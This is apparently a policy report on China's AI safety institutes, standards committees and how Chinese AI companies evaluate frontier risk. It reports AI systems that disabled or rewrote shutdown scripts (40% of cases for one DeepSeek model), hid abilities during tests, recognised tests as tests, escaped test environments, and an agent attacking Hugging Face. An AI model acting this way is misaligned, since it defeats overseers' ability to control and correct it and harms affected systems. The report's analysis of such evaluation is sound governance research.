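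CCID is a surprising choice because it does little work on AI and mostly serves industry bodies such as the semiconductor association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests that it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent industrial development among members who care more about safety. The network's name is similarly ambiguous, with "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

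At the launch, CnAISDA presented a text with six proposals. One calls for scientific consensus on red lines and, in the English version, for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version makes a weaker request for early warning about such systems, without mentioning thresholds. Both versions address governments, scientists and companies worldwide, and neither gives a member institute a task inside China.

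In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that the network had separate staff, research teams or a budget, whereas Britain had set up its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. In October the same three analysts reported in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA still had no staff or budget.

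Fu Ying, the former diplomat who became CnAISDA's public champion, wrote at its launch that the network had government support. Some months later, Huo Fupeng became the first official to confirm this publicly, according to Concordia AI. Huo, who heads a centre for innovation at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, spoke at a session that CnAISDA hosted at the World AI Conference in July 2025. He also praised the Shanghai laboratory's AI-45° principle. Singer and colleagues had guessed a month earlier that the planning agency might be the network's sponsor, and Huo's appearance fits that guess. But "support" could mean anything from funding to permission, and the planning agency does not license AI models.

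CnAISDA had changed little by the summer of 2026. On 18 July, at that year's conference, it organised a closed-door evening meeting about testing frontier models and getting countries to recognise each other's safety standards. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), an account from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists the same eight founding institutions and describes CnAISDA as "representing China". It includes research on frontier safety evaluation among the network's aims, but the tests presented that evening came from members, such as the benchmarks by a Tsinghua team that Andrew Yao described. The account does not mention a director, a budget or a joint testing programme.

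### Why China chose a network

Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute in a discussion with Max Tegmark at BAAI's conference in June 2024. A month later the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", and some observers expected a new agency. Several groups then seemed to be competing for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese national institute.

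Singer and colleagues think a network let the government avoid choosing one institution over the others. Each could continue its existing work, and the leadership could proceed without committing to an approach to regulation. China had precedents in Canada, France and India, which had already divided the job among existing bodies. This explanation draws on dozens of interviews and is convincing, though the government has not published its reasons.

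China may also have chosen a coalition of existing institutions over a new agency because it was faster to set up. Ten members, among them Kenya and the European Union, formed an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Some Chinese experts attended, but China was not a member. DigiChina infers that this was at least partly because China had no national institute. A coalition could be ready for the Paris summit three months later, while a new agency would have needed staff, premises and a place in the bureaucracy.

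The drawback of such a network is that nobody is clearly in charge. CnAISDA has no known procedure for settling disagreements between members, so if BAAI and CAICT disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, a company would not know whose finding to act on.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is not listed as a member of CnAISDA, although safety is its main purpose. Neither CnAISDA nor the government has explained why. The likelier reason is rivalry, because an organisation already calling itself an AI safety institute would have looked like the national one if it had joined. A Shanghai body with a similar name, founded in July 2024, is also absent. Beijing-AISI's role serving the city of Beijing can't be the whole reason, since BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory also depend on city funding.

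The exclusion matters less than it seems. Zeng Yi, who directs Beijing-AISI, also works at the Institute of Automation, and CnAISDA lists him among its experts. He used the network's Chinese name on a slide at the United Nations in September 2024, five months before the launch. Outside the network, his staff contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, alongside people from universities and companies in several countries.

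### The working group on AI safety standards

The Shanghai laboratory's most important official role is on the standards committee TC260. On 20 March 2026 the committee announced Working Group 9, on AI safety, with Zhou Bowen as chair. AI safety had previously belonged to a group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies.

Zhou's four vice-chairs come from bodies closer to the central government, as *AI Safety in China #26* reports:

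| Vice-chair | Employer |
|---|---|
| Wei Kai | CAICT |
| Zhang Zhen | CNCERT, the national team for cybersecurity emergencies |
| Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security |
| Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center |

The group's formal scope is to survey AI safety standards, propose a system of them and develop individual standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group can therefore propose what the country's safety standards should cover, but its scope does not include testing models, and frontier risk is only one part of the subject.

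A chair has the most influence early in the process. Zhou can presumably shape the agenda, press for particular projects and steer discussion. He used the first meeting, on 31 March, to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results. He can't issue a standard himself. The national standards authority oversees committees like TC260. Under its charter, a sister committee for data standards organises its work according to plans the authority has approved, and submits finished standards for approval. TC260 very likely works in much the same way.

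Most of the drafting is also up to others. TC260's rules make a "leading organization" responsible for writing and revising each standard, according to an English version published by SESEC (2019), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. The members also have their own interests. The working group had 89 member organisations in spring 2026, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026).

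If Zhou wanted a standard for restricting any model that crosses his laboratory's yellow line for self-replication, he could propose the project and find an organisation to lead it. He would then have to persuade committee members that sell AI, get the committee's support and wait for higher authorities to approve the project. Most Chinese national standards are recommendations, so companies could still legally ignore this one. Making the rule compulsory would require a mandatory standard and a regulator to enforce it.

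For example, the group's list already includes a mandatory standard for AI agents, proposed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It would require human intervention in high-risk operations, continuous monitoring and a means of emergency shutdown, all of which bear on loss of control. The chair's working group is handling a potentially powerful rule, but the regulator proposed it and China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, leads the drafting. Some participants object that the definition of an agent is unclear and that binding rules could hold back an immature technology.

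The group's other early priorities are mixed. TC260's list for 2026 includes agent safety and safety guardrails, but also personal data and AI services that imitate people. It has no separate item for biological weapons or deception by models. A broader plan may follow, as *AI Safety in China #26* expects the working group to revise TC260's January 2025 draft map of 24 current and future standards, which included planned standards on loss of control and alignment. That revision would be a better measure of Zhou's influence than his title.

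The priorities for 2026 include "capability maturity assessment", which would grade how well organisations manage AI safety. In July Xu Jia, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory, presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model" at CnAISDA's meeting. The laboratory may be supplying the method for a national standard, though the shared term could also come from an approach common in cybersecurity.

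The industry ministry has its own AI standards committee, separate from TC260, whose remit includes identifying risks and governing safety. Its founding plan places the secretariat at CAICT. The committee sets industry standards, which rank below national ones. With the secretariat and a vice-chair in the TC260 group, CAICT has a stronger position in standard-setting than any of the four institutes, except perhaps the Shanghai laboratory.

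### The national safety framework

TC260 also publishes China's main guidance on AI risk, which it has updated every September since 2024. The preface to the latest edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can predict or control. A box on unexpected behaviour describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems.

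Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for this kind of danger, but the box attributes its examples to industry reports and cites no Chinese institute. The preface credits the internet regulator with guiding the work and TC260 with organising it. Specialist bodies, research institutes and companies took part, but the preface does not name them. An institute's name in the acknowledgements would show that its staff contributed, but little about how much they wrote or whether anyone adopted their advice.

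The previous edition, version 2.0, had a more specific organiser in CNCERT, which brought the contributors together in 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. CNCERT, a security body with operational duties and a vice-chair in Zhou's group, was therefore coordinating national guidance before the group existed.

The Shanghai laboratory did help explain version 2.0. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, wrote a commentary on the regulator's website calling the edition a "major leap" because its core aim had become keeping AI under human control. The regulator evidently trusts the laboratory to interpret its policy, but explaining a finished document requires much less authority than deciding its contents.

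Even an institute that directly helped write the framework would gain limited power from doing so, because the framework is a technical document, not a law. Its general principles include research into shared norms for catastrophic AI risks, but that passage does not assign the research to anyone.

### Tasks that went to other bodies

When ministries needed practical safety work done in 2026, they mostly turned to their own organisations.

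| Task | Body in charge | Relevance to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, February 2026 | CAICT | Includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields |
| Warnings about the agent program OpenClaw, February and March 2026 | The industry ministry's vulnerability database, CNCERT and the Ministry of State Security | Agents that attackers hijack or that misread instructions |
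| New safety benchmark, July 2026 | National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | None of its six main dimensions covers dangerous capabilities |

The July benchmark is the clearest example of work the four institutes might have expected to get. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the industry ministry's research centre was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. In its notice, the centre argued that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance and that industry needed a standard testing platform. The centre published the notice a year after the Shanghai laboratory released its own framework and tests.

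The six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. These are closer to a Chinese regulator's ordinary work than to risks such as biological weapons or self-replication, so the centre may have wanted a different product from the one Shanghai offers. The institutes could also join as outside experts. But the ministry kept control of the design, and companies that need to show compliance will probably focus more on the ministry's benchmark.

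CAICT's benchmark overlaps more with the Shanghai laboratory's tests. Its February update added a section on frontier safety that covers deception, loss of control and models' self-awareness. However, CAICT planned to test only some of the new categories in the first half of 2026, and its first results covered agents on personal devices. The Shanghai laboratory had published much more on frontier risk by then. CAICT, the ministry's think tank, has the stronger mandate, but the city's laboratory has published fuller tests, which makes it hard to identify a single national institute.

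OpenClaw was an unplanned test of which bodies the state relies on. As the program spread, the vulnerability database issued the first warning, CNCERT followed, and the Ministry of State Security published a guide titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". CAICT researchers helped find and fix a flaw, and Beijing-AISI produced a tool for checking the program's security. *AI Safety in China #26* does not mention BAAI or the Shanghai laboratory in its account of the response. The problem was mainly cybersecurity, where CNCERT would naturally lead, so the response is only modest evidence of who would act if a model were escaping control.

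Membership of official-sounding committees adds little to the institutes' mandate. BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory were founding members of a cybersecurity association's committee on AI safety governance, along with 56 other organisations, according to Gao's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei were among the companies that initiated the committee.

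### Diplomacy

CnAISDA gives the institutes a recognised way to meet foreign safety researchers. Some contacts go beyond meetings, and Singer and colleagues note that Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming. Wang Jian, the director of Zhejiang Lab, has a more formal international role. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved him as one of two Chinese members of a 40-person scientific panel that reports each year on AI's opportunities and risks. Members serve in a personal capacity, so his seat does not make Zhejiang Lab a national authority on risk. Still, the director of an institute with little published work on frontier safety holds one of the most prominent positions on the subject.

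The foreign ministry handles talks between governments. Its Coordinator for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, presented China's position at a press conference before the 2026 World AI Conference, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The dialogue on AI between the United States and China was still taking shape that summer, with talks due in September. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times about China's policy ahead of those talks, mentions nobody from the institutes. Apart from President Xi, the Chinese officials it cites work on diplomacy or state security.

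No public evidence shows that institute staff attended the official US–China dialogue, but they may have advised the negotiators. For example, diplomats discussing a notification system for AI incidents would need a definition of an incident, which scientists from the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT could supply without joining the delegation. Such advice would not make the scientists representatives of the state, a role that so far only CnAISDA claims on the institutes' behalf.

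### A national institute in the making, or a voice abroad

Outside analysts largely agree about what CnAISDA does now. Singer and colleagues consider representing China abroad its main function, and in AI Frontiers they call it more of an engagement platform than a supervision system. They are hopeful about its future. They think the network has raised the standing of people sincerely worried about catastrophic risk and could lead to government capacity for monitoring frontier models. They cite as evidence the April 2025 Politburo session on AI, which called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

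In September 2025, Geopolitechs predicted that even CnAISDA's diplomatic role would not last. It expected the internet regulator to keep control at home through TC260, and a new world organisation for AI to replace CnAISDA as China's main channel for diplomacy on AI.

President Xi launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan (Caixin Global, *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations*, 2026). TC260 names it as a platform for international cooperation in the principles of Framework 3.0, in a passage that does not mention CnAISDA. Thome's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) describes the conference as a turning point in China's pitch for global AI governance, and a body of governments suits that ambition better than a network of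 institutes.

Still, the prediction was only half right. CnAISDA has probably lost political importance but kept its function. It held its July meeting within days of the launch, and its foreign guests came mostly from countries that have, or have had, their own safety institutes. The new organisation seems to be for governments, many of them in developing countries, and CnAISDA for researchers and officials who want to compare tests.

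The hopeful reading also looks half right, because domestic capacity has grown, though mostly outside CnAISDA. Zhou's working group can propose standards, and CAICT has added frontier risks to its benchmark. If a Chinese safety institute is emerging, its work is divided among regulators, ministry think tanks and the Shanghai laboratory, with BAAI involved mainly in diplomacy.

The next decision to watch is who will test models before release. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the 2026 conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Beijing to step up such testing and tighten its rules on what companies can release. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group notes that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. The internet regulator could add frontier risks to its existing review of generative AI and carry out the tests through CNCERT or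 CAICT. It could also appoint Shanghai AI Laboratory as a tester, with a budget and the right to see unreleased models. The laboratory does not get that mandate or access from its director's chairmanship.

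## How Chinese AI companies treat the institutes on frontier risk

No known rule obliges Alibaba, DeepSeek or Tencent to show a model to Shanghai AI Laboratory or BAAI, so the institutes' influence depends mostly on what the companies choose to do. Several large developers became noticeably more careful about frontier risk in the autumn of 2026, but they relied mainly on their own measures and outside evaluators such as Concordia AI. There is no well-documented case of a Chinese company changing a release because a state-backed institute advised it to.

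### Five meanings of deference

A company could defer to an institute in at least five ways, but an observer would need to rule out a more ordinary explanation for each.

| What the company does | Evidence that would show it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the institute's benchmark | A published frontier-risk score from that benchmark | A good score helps to sell the model |
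| Adopts its thresholds | A company policy that names the threshold and the response to crossing it | A regulator or a foreign customer wanted a policy |
| Gives it a model before release | A testing agreement, or test dates earlier than the release | The company wants technical help |
| Changes a release on its advice | A delay, safeguard or dropped feature that the company credits to the institute | The company's engineers had already decided on it |
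| Leaves frontier-risk research to it | Company decisions that rely on the institute's findings | The company has little interest in frontier risk |

The strongest sign that a company takes an institute seriously on frontier risk is that it changes a release because of the institute's work, since the company gives something up. Adopting an institute's risk threshold is nearly as strong, because it commits the company to act later, when acting may be expensive. Using an institute's benchmark or showing the institute every new model is weaker evidence, because a company could do either for years without changing anything.

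### Benchmarks

Chinese companies submit models for testing to CAICT, a state body that is not one of the four main institutes. Companies that registered for its 2026 tests could earn certificates, according to ChinAI. In July 2025 CAICT released ratings of 15 models, apparently for how safely they write code. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Z.AI and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated nine of the 15 as medium risk and two as high risk.

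A coding model with weak safeguards could help an attacker, so these tests are somewhat relevant to frontier risk. Other CAICT work is less relevant. CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, jointly tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 per cent of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. They called this a new type of "content security risk", which suggests they were mostly worried about forbidden or offensive material.

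These tests don't show that companies act on the results. CAICT may not have needed the companies' help, since anyone can download many of the models from these three developers. It anonymises most of its findings. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025) reports that CAICT tested 16 models in late 2024, including one from DeepSeek, without publicly attributing scores to companies. CAICT later wrote that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output had risen by 200 per cent under attack, but didn't name the model. Customers had no way to find out whether the developer had fixed the weakness.

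Of the four main institutes, the Shanghai laboratory has the best-known testing platform, OpenCompass, which covers hundreds of benchmarks for open and closed models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) compares its importance in China to that of LM Arena, a popular ranking site, elsewhere. But a company that quotes a mathematics score from OpenCompass or BAAI's FlagEval is advertising its model, not deferring to the institute on risk. Publishing a score for self-replication or help with biological weapons would be much better evidence of deference, particularly if the score was bad.

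### Thresholds and the 2024 commitments

Z.AI has come closest to adopting an institute's thresholds. In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI co-wrote the open-weight companion to the Shanghai laboratory's risk framework. People at a leading developer have therefore worked through the laboratory's risk zones in detail and publicly recommended a version of them. This is a sign of influence, but it would be stronger if Z.AI had also promised to apply the zones to its own models and published each model's zone.

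Most other companies have made only general promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which CAICT runs. According to AI Frontiers, the text closely resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The companies therefore took their promises largely from that international agreement. The Shanghai laboratory's framework came out seven months later, so it could not have been their source.

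It is uncertain how well Chinese companies comply with the Seoul commitments. In October 2025, AI Frontiers wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, though it also described compliance elsewhere as patchy.

CAICT and its partners presented an updated set of commitments at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. An unsigned reader comment below the article calls this highly misleading, saying that the second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had naturally not signed yet. The comment adds that DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed that same month how they had implemented the original commitments.

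An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but this one is specific and links to a CAICT page on the commitments. The comment is hard to reconcile with Secrss's report that 22 companies had signed the updated text. The 22 may have been all the companies that had joined the original commitments by then. DeepSeek could also have reported on its old promises and declined to make new ones. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that it dropped out. If the comment is right, DeepSeek's disclosure shows only what the company said about itself. A dated list of signatories for each text would settle most of the dispute.

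Even if companies complied fully, that would be weak evidence that they defer to the four institutes. The Shanghai laboratory helped release the 2025 text, but companies made the commitments through CAICT's alliance, and they have other reasons to stay on good terms with a think tank inside the ministry that oversees them.

### Access before release

The Shanghai laboratory probably has the technical skill to test unreleased models. It trains large models itself, so its staff know how to work with a model's internal data and intermediate versions as well as its answers. But Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the 2026 World AI Conference, finds little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand early access to models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.AI or Baidu. He also finds little evidence that the laboratory's findings automatically influence whether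 regulators approve a model.

Companies have a good reason not to volunteer their models for evaluation. Triolo points out that the laboratory develops models and operates commercially, as well as being a possible evaluator of other developers' models. Alibaba might reasonably hesitate to show an unreleased model to an organisation that trains its own, because that organisation would learn a lot about Alibaba's progress. A strict confidentiality agreement or a separate testing team within the laboratory could reduce this problem.

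Chinese rules do not require companies to involve the institutes. In an interview that ChinAI recommends, the law professor Zhang Linghan explains that China's regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. A company that follows this system would report a serious problem to an official, who might or might not ask an institute for advice.

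Two developers have nevertheless let outsiders examine a model around the time of its release. Z.AI gave security partners access to GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Tencent's 81-page system card for Hy4, which describes the model's abilities, risks and test results, includes independent evaluations of frontier risks. Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include such evaluations in a system card, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

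Thorbecke does not name Tencent's evaluators, so one of them could be a state-backed institute. If the Shanghai laboratory was among them, Hy4 might be the first good example of any of the four institutes getting early access.

The timing of the tests would matter too. Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on 4 November and promised the weights and system cards within days. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026) reports that the company published both on 20 November. An evaluator who finished by early November could have affected the launch, and one who finished a week later could still have affected the decision to publish the weights, which matters more for an open model.

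### DeepSeek's choice of Concordia AI

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, rather than a state-backed institute, to assess its open-weight model V4 Pro 0813. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, interpreted the findings and published the results on 26 November 2026. DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. The two organisations agreed the fee in advance, so it did not depend on the outcome.

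The testers used the model through its online interface, with and without additional guardrails. They compared it with the April version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

| Risk area | Main result for V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Can help users find and exploit weaknesses, but cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on selected tests and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
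| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but is behind the strongest of the tested models |
| Harmful manipulation | Less covert than its predecessor; avoids harmful persuasion much more often than before, but clearly less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods; rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

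In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open models. Its defences were relatively weak. Attacks that adapted to its answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The lower scores are more relevant for a determined attacker, who can run the open weights without guardrails.

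The shutdown result is hard to interpret because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised the shutdown tests as tests. The model might behave better when it detects a test, in which case the true rate would be higher than 40 per cent. It might also treat the test as a puzzle that it is expected to solve by rewriting the script, and not interfere with a real shutdown command. The drop to 12 per cent still suggests that the guardrails make a large difference under the same test conditions.

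The assessment's main weakness is that Concordia AI tested the model only from outside, without the worst-case retraining that its own open-weight companion calls for. Such retraining could easily worsen the result for biology, where the model already beats some human baselines.

Concordia AI also has commercial ties. DeepSeek paid for the work, and Z.AI, whose model served as a comparison, had just co-written the companion with Concordia AI. The terms of the contract reduce the concern about DeepSeek's payment, and the unflattering results on attacks and shutdown suggest that the evaluators were not lenient with DeepSeek.

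The assessment probably came too late to affect the release. The "0813" in the model's name appears to mean 13 August, 15 weeks before the assessment was published. Concordia AI may have shared early findings with DeepSeek, but it does not report that DeepSeek delayed anything or added a safeguard in response. The model was safer than its April predecessor, but DeepSeek had made those improvements before the evaluators tested it.

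DeepSeek's reasons for choosing Concordia AI are not public. It may have done so simply because Concordia AI, unlike the Shanghai laboratory, does not develop competing models. Concordia AI's credibility abroad could also have mattered, since a company with European users might well prefer an evaluator that EU regulators already know. In 2026 the European AI Office picked Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on outside evaluators, and "systemic risk", the term in the assessment's title, comes from EU law on general-purpose AI.

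Alvin Wang Graylin, who also attended the 2026 conference, describes DeepSeek as partially state-owned, but its state ties evidently did not lead it to turn to a state institute. This suggests that state ownership does not automatically make a company defer to state research bodies.

Some of the Shanghai laboratory's ideas may still have reached DeepSeek indirectly. The assessment covers the same five dangers for which version 2.0 of the laboratory's framework sets red lines, and Concordia AI co-wrote that framework. This would mean the laboratory influenced the evaluator's choice of subjects, which is useful but much less than influencing DeepSeek's releases.

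### Measures the companies took themselves

The clearest changes in conduct during 2026 came from the companies' own decisions about training data, release methods and staff.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor. The model therefore kept about five sixths of the improvement in hacking that it would otherwise have had. Moonshot made a real sacrifice, because a lower score makes the model less attractive to some customers, but the sacrifice is modest compared with the overall increase in risk.

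Reducing a model's cyber skills can also hurt defenders. Graylin and colleagues recount that when OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the site defended itself with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 after a closed American model refused to help. A developer that removes hacking knowledge therefore has to weigh the effect on attackers against the effect on defenders. An institute with no product to sell could advise on that choice, but Moonshot is not known to have asked one.

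Tencent took a similar step with Hy4. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent limited cybersecurity training data to reduce the risk of misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research. Limits on cyber data would do little to prevent biological misuse, so Tencent presumably took other steps there. Restricting the data was particularly sensible because Tencent also published the pretrained base version, which normally lacks the later training that teaches a model to refuse. Leaving knowledge out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that would still work in that version.

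Z.AI carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and then published its weights in stages. The open-weight companion also recommends staged release for models in the yellow zone, but Z.AI could not have been following the published text, because Concordia AI's newsletter of 10 September covered the staged release two months before the companion appeared. Z.AI may have drawn on version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, from July, or on early drafts of the companion. It is also quite possible that the companion based its advice on Z.AI's experience.

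ByteDance had a new safety department by mid-October, according to the same newsletter. The department's influence depends on whether it can stop a launch and whether it reports to the people who want the launch. Its name alone does not establish either, or how much of its work concerns frontier risk. Still, by setting it up, ByteDance is not leaving safety entirely to the institutes in Shanghai and Beijing.

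Alibaba is the most ambiguous case. It introduced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed, which could reflect caution, commercial interest or both. People who run Chinese AI companies told Graylin that Alibaba's more closed approach to certain models was a business decision, and keeping a strong model closed lets a company charge for it. The decision to close the model would look the same from outside under either motive.

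The timing suggests that these companies were under pressure from several sources. The Hugging Face attack in July gave developers an example of an agent causing unintended harm. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. Thorbecke points to debates abroad and to official plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. By late October the government had new export controls on AI, which gave companies another reason to show that they could manage powerful models responsibly.

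The institutes may have helped create some of this pressure, for instance by advising regulators or through Zhou Bowen's post at TC260. If so, companies would be responding to the regulator, and the institutes' influence would depend on how much of their advice officials accepted.

### The SemiAnalysis count

Before these measures, Chinese developers had published very little about safety tests. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) takes these figures from Reuters.

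| Public information about safety tests | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Result for the specific model, available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result for the specific model, available only later | 22 | 2.6% |
| No disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Remainder | 13 | 1.5% |

The 31 releases with a matching result make up 3.6 per cent of the total. Another 813 had no safety disclosure, and the published summary does not account for the remaining 13. Those 13 probably had some safety disclosure that SemiAnalysis could not treat as a result for a specific model, such as a general statement about a family of models. Even if all 13 had full test results, the share would rise only to 5.1 per cent.

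The number of safety results published by launch matters more for decisions about release. Only nine models had a result published early enough for outsiders to object before many people used them. Thorbecke is too generous in describing 3.6 per cent of the releases as "accompanied" by a safety report, since most of those results were published after launch.

In other ways the count probably makes the companies look worse than they are. Chinese developers often release one model in many sizes and versions. A company that published eight versions and reported tests only for the largest would score one in eight, even though the untested versions might be weaker and less dangerous. The count also goes back to 2021, when far fewer people worried about severe harm from language models. Counting only each company's strongest model each year would cover fewer models but be more informative.

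Western AI companies also disclose too little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud alongside the American companies xAI and Meta in a second tier of companies with major gaps in what they disclosed about risk assessment. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) described inadequate safety as a global problem and gave the lowest score to Mistral, a French company. The existence of state-backed institutes is therefore not needed to explain why Chinese companies disclose too little.

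### What silence can mean

Some of the 813 releases without published test results may have been tested. A company may publish nothing because it never tests its models, because it keeps its results private, or because it relies on an institute or on CAICT, which holds the results. If companies in all three situations would nearly always publish nothing, the absence of published results does not make any of these explanations more likely than it was before.

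Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public probably do some private testing, mainly for prohibited content, because the internet regulator reviews these products before launch. This is little evidence that they test for frontier risks, since a company could test its model on thousands of politically sensitive questions and never check whether the model can copy itself to another server.

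Chinese AI companies seem more likely to be neglecting frontier risk than relying on the institutes to study it. Graylin's contacts told him that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. He found growing attention to loss of control in some safety institutions, but this doesn't show that companies have delegated the research to them. A company that had done so would need to read the findings and have someone ready to act on them.

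Several of his contacts also argued that shortages of computing power leave companies with less of it for safety tests. That would be a good reason to let a state laboratory with its own machines do the work. The argument also suits people who want the United States to relax its export controls. Safety tests need little computing power compared with training, so the shortage may explain why a busy company runs fewer of them, but it is a weaker excuse for running none.

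The institutes can also test models without much cooperation from companies. According to Thorbecke, a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early components of loss of control. Researchers can do this because the weights are public. Developers can easily use the findings without having asked for them, or ignore them.

Companies that relied on an institute would have some reason to advertise it, since approval from a respected national laboratory could reassure customers and officials. The lack of such advertising is therefore evidence that companies don't rely heavily on the institutes, but it is weak evidence, because an institute might insist on confidentiality and many customers care more about price and performance.

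### Shared staff and joint papers

The institutes could also influence companies without any formal agreement, through researchers who change jobs. A doctoral student might help design a deception test at the Shanghai laboratory and then take a job at ByteDance, where the test becomes routine. ByteDance would not need to announce that it had adopted an institute's method, and the student's new colleagues might not know where it came from. This probably happens fairly often because the field has few specialists.

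The best-known moves were from companies to institutes. Zhou Bowen and Wang Jian both worked for technology companies before they led institutes. Directors with this background understand what companies will accept, which makes their advice more practical. The same background may also make them reluctant to recommend anything that would seriously slow a company down.

Joint papers would be easier to count than conversations or job changes. If Alibaba's engineers regularly wrote safety papers with Shanghai AI Lab, the lab's methods could directly reach Alibaba's training. But the February 2026 update to the lab's risk tests lists no company among its authors' affiliations. This is only one report, and a full count of company co-authors on the lab's safety papers since 2024 would be more reliable.

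Z.AI offers the best case that the institutes have quietly influenced a company. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines alongside three leaders of BAAI, more than two years before the company cautiously released GLM-5.3 and worked on the open-weight companion. Tang Jie, one of its founders, has said that making self-improving AI safe will require international cooperation. Years of contact with scientists worried about AI risk may well have affected how the company handles its models.

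But Zhang may have attended the Beijing meeting because he was already concerned, in which case that concern would explain both his attendance and his company's caution. The case is also weaker because Tencent and Moonshot, which had no signatories at the first four dialogues, took similar steps. Both limited cyber training data in the autumn of 2026, and Tencent published outside tests of frontier risks. Personal ties to the institutes may still have made Z.AI act earlier or more thoroughly.

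## Military and security ties and their effect on cooperation

Two of the four main institutes, BAAI and Peng Cheng Laboratory, are on the US Entity List because American officials concluded that they support China's military. Foreign researchers can still legally read their papers, meet their scientists and work with them on openly published research. But the listings have made American universities wary of nearly all contact, even though there is little public evidence about what each institute does for the army or police.

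### The decision to list BAAI

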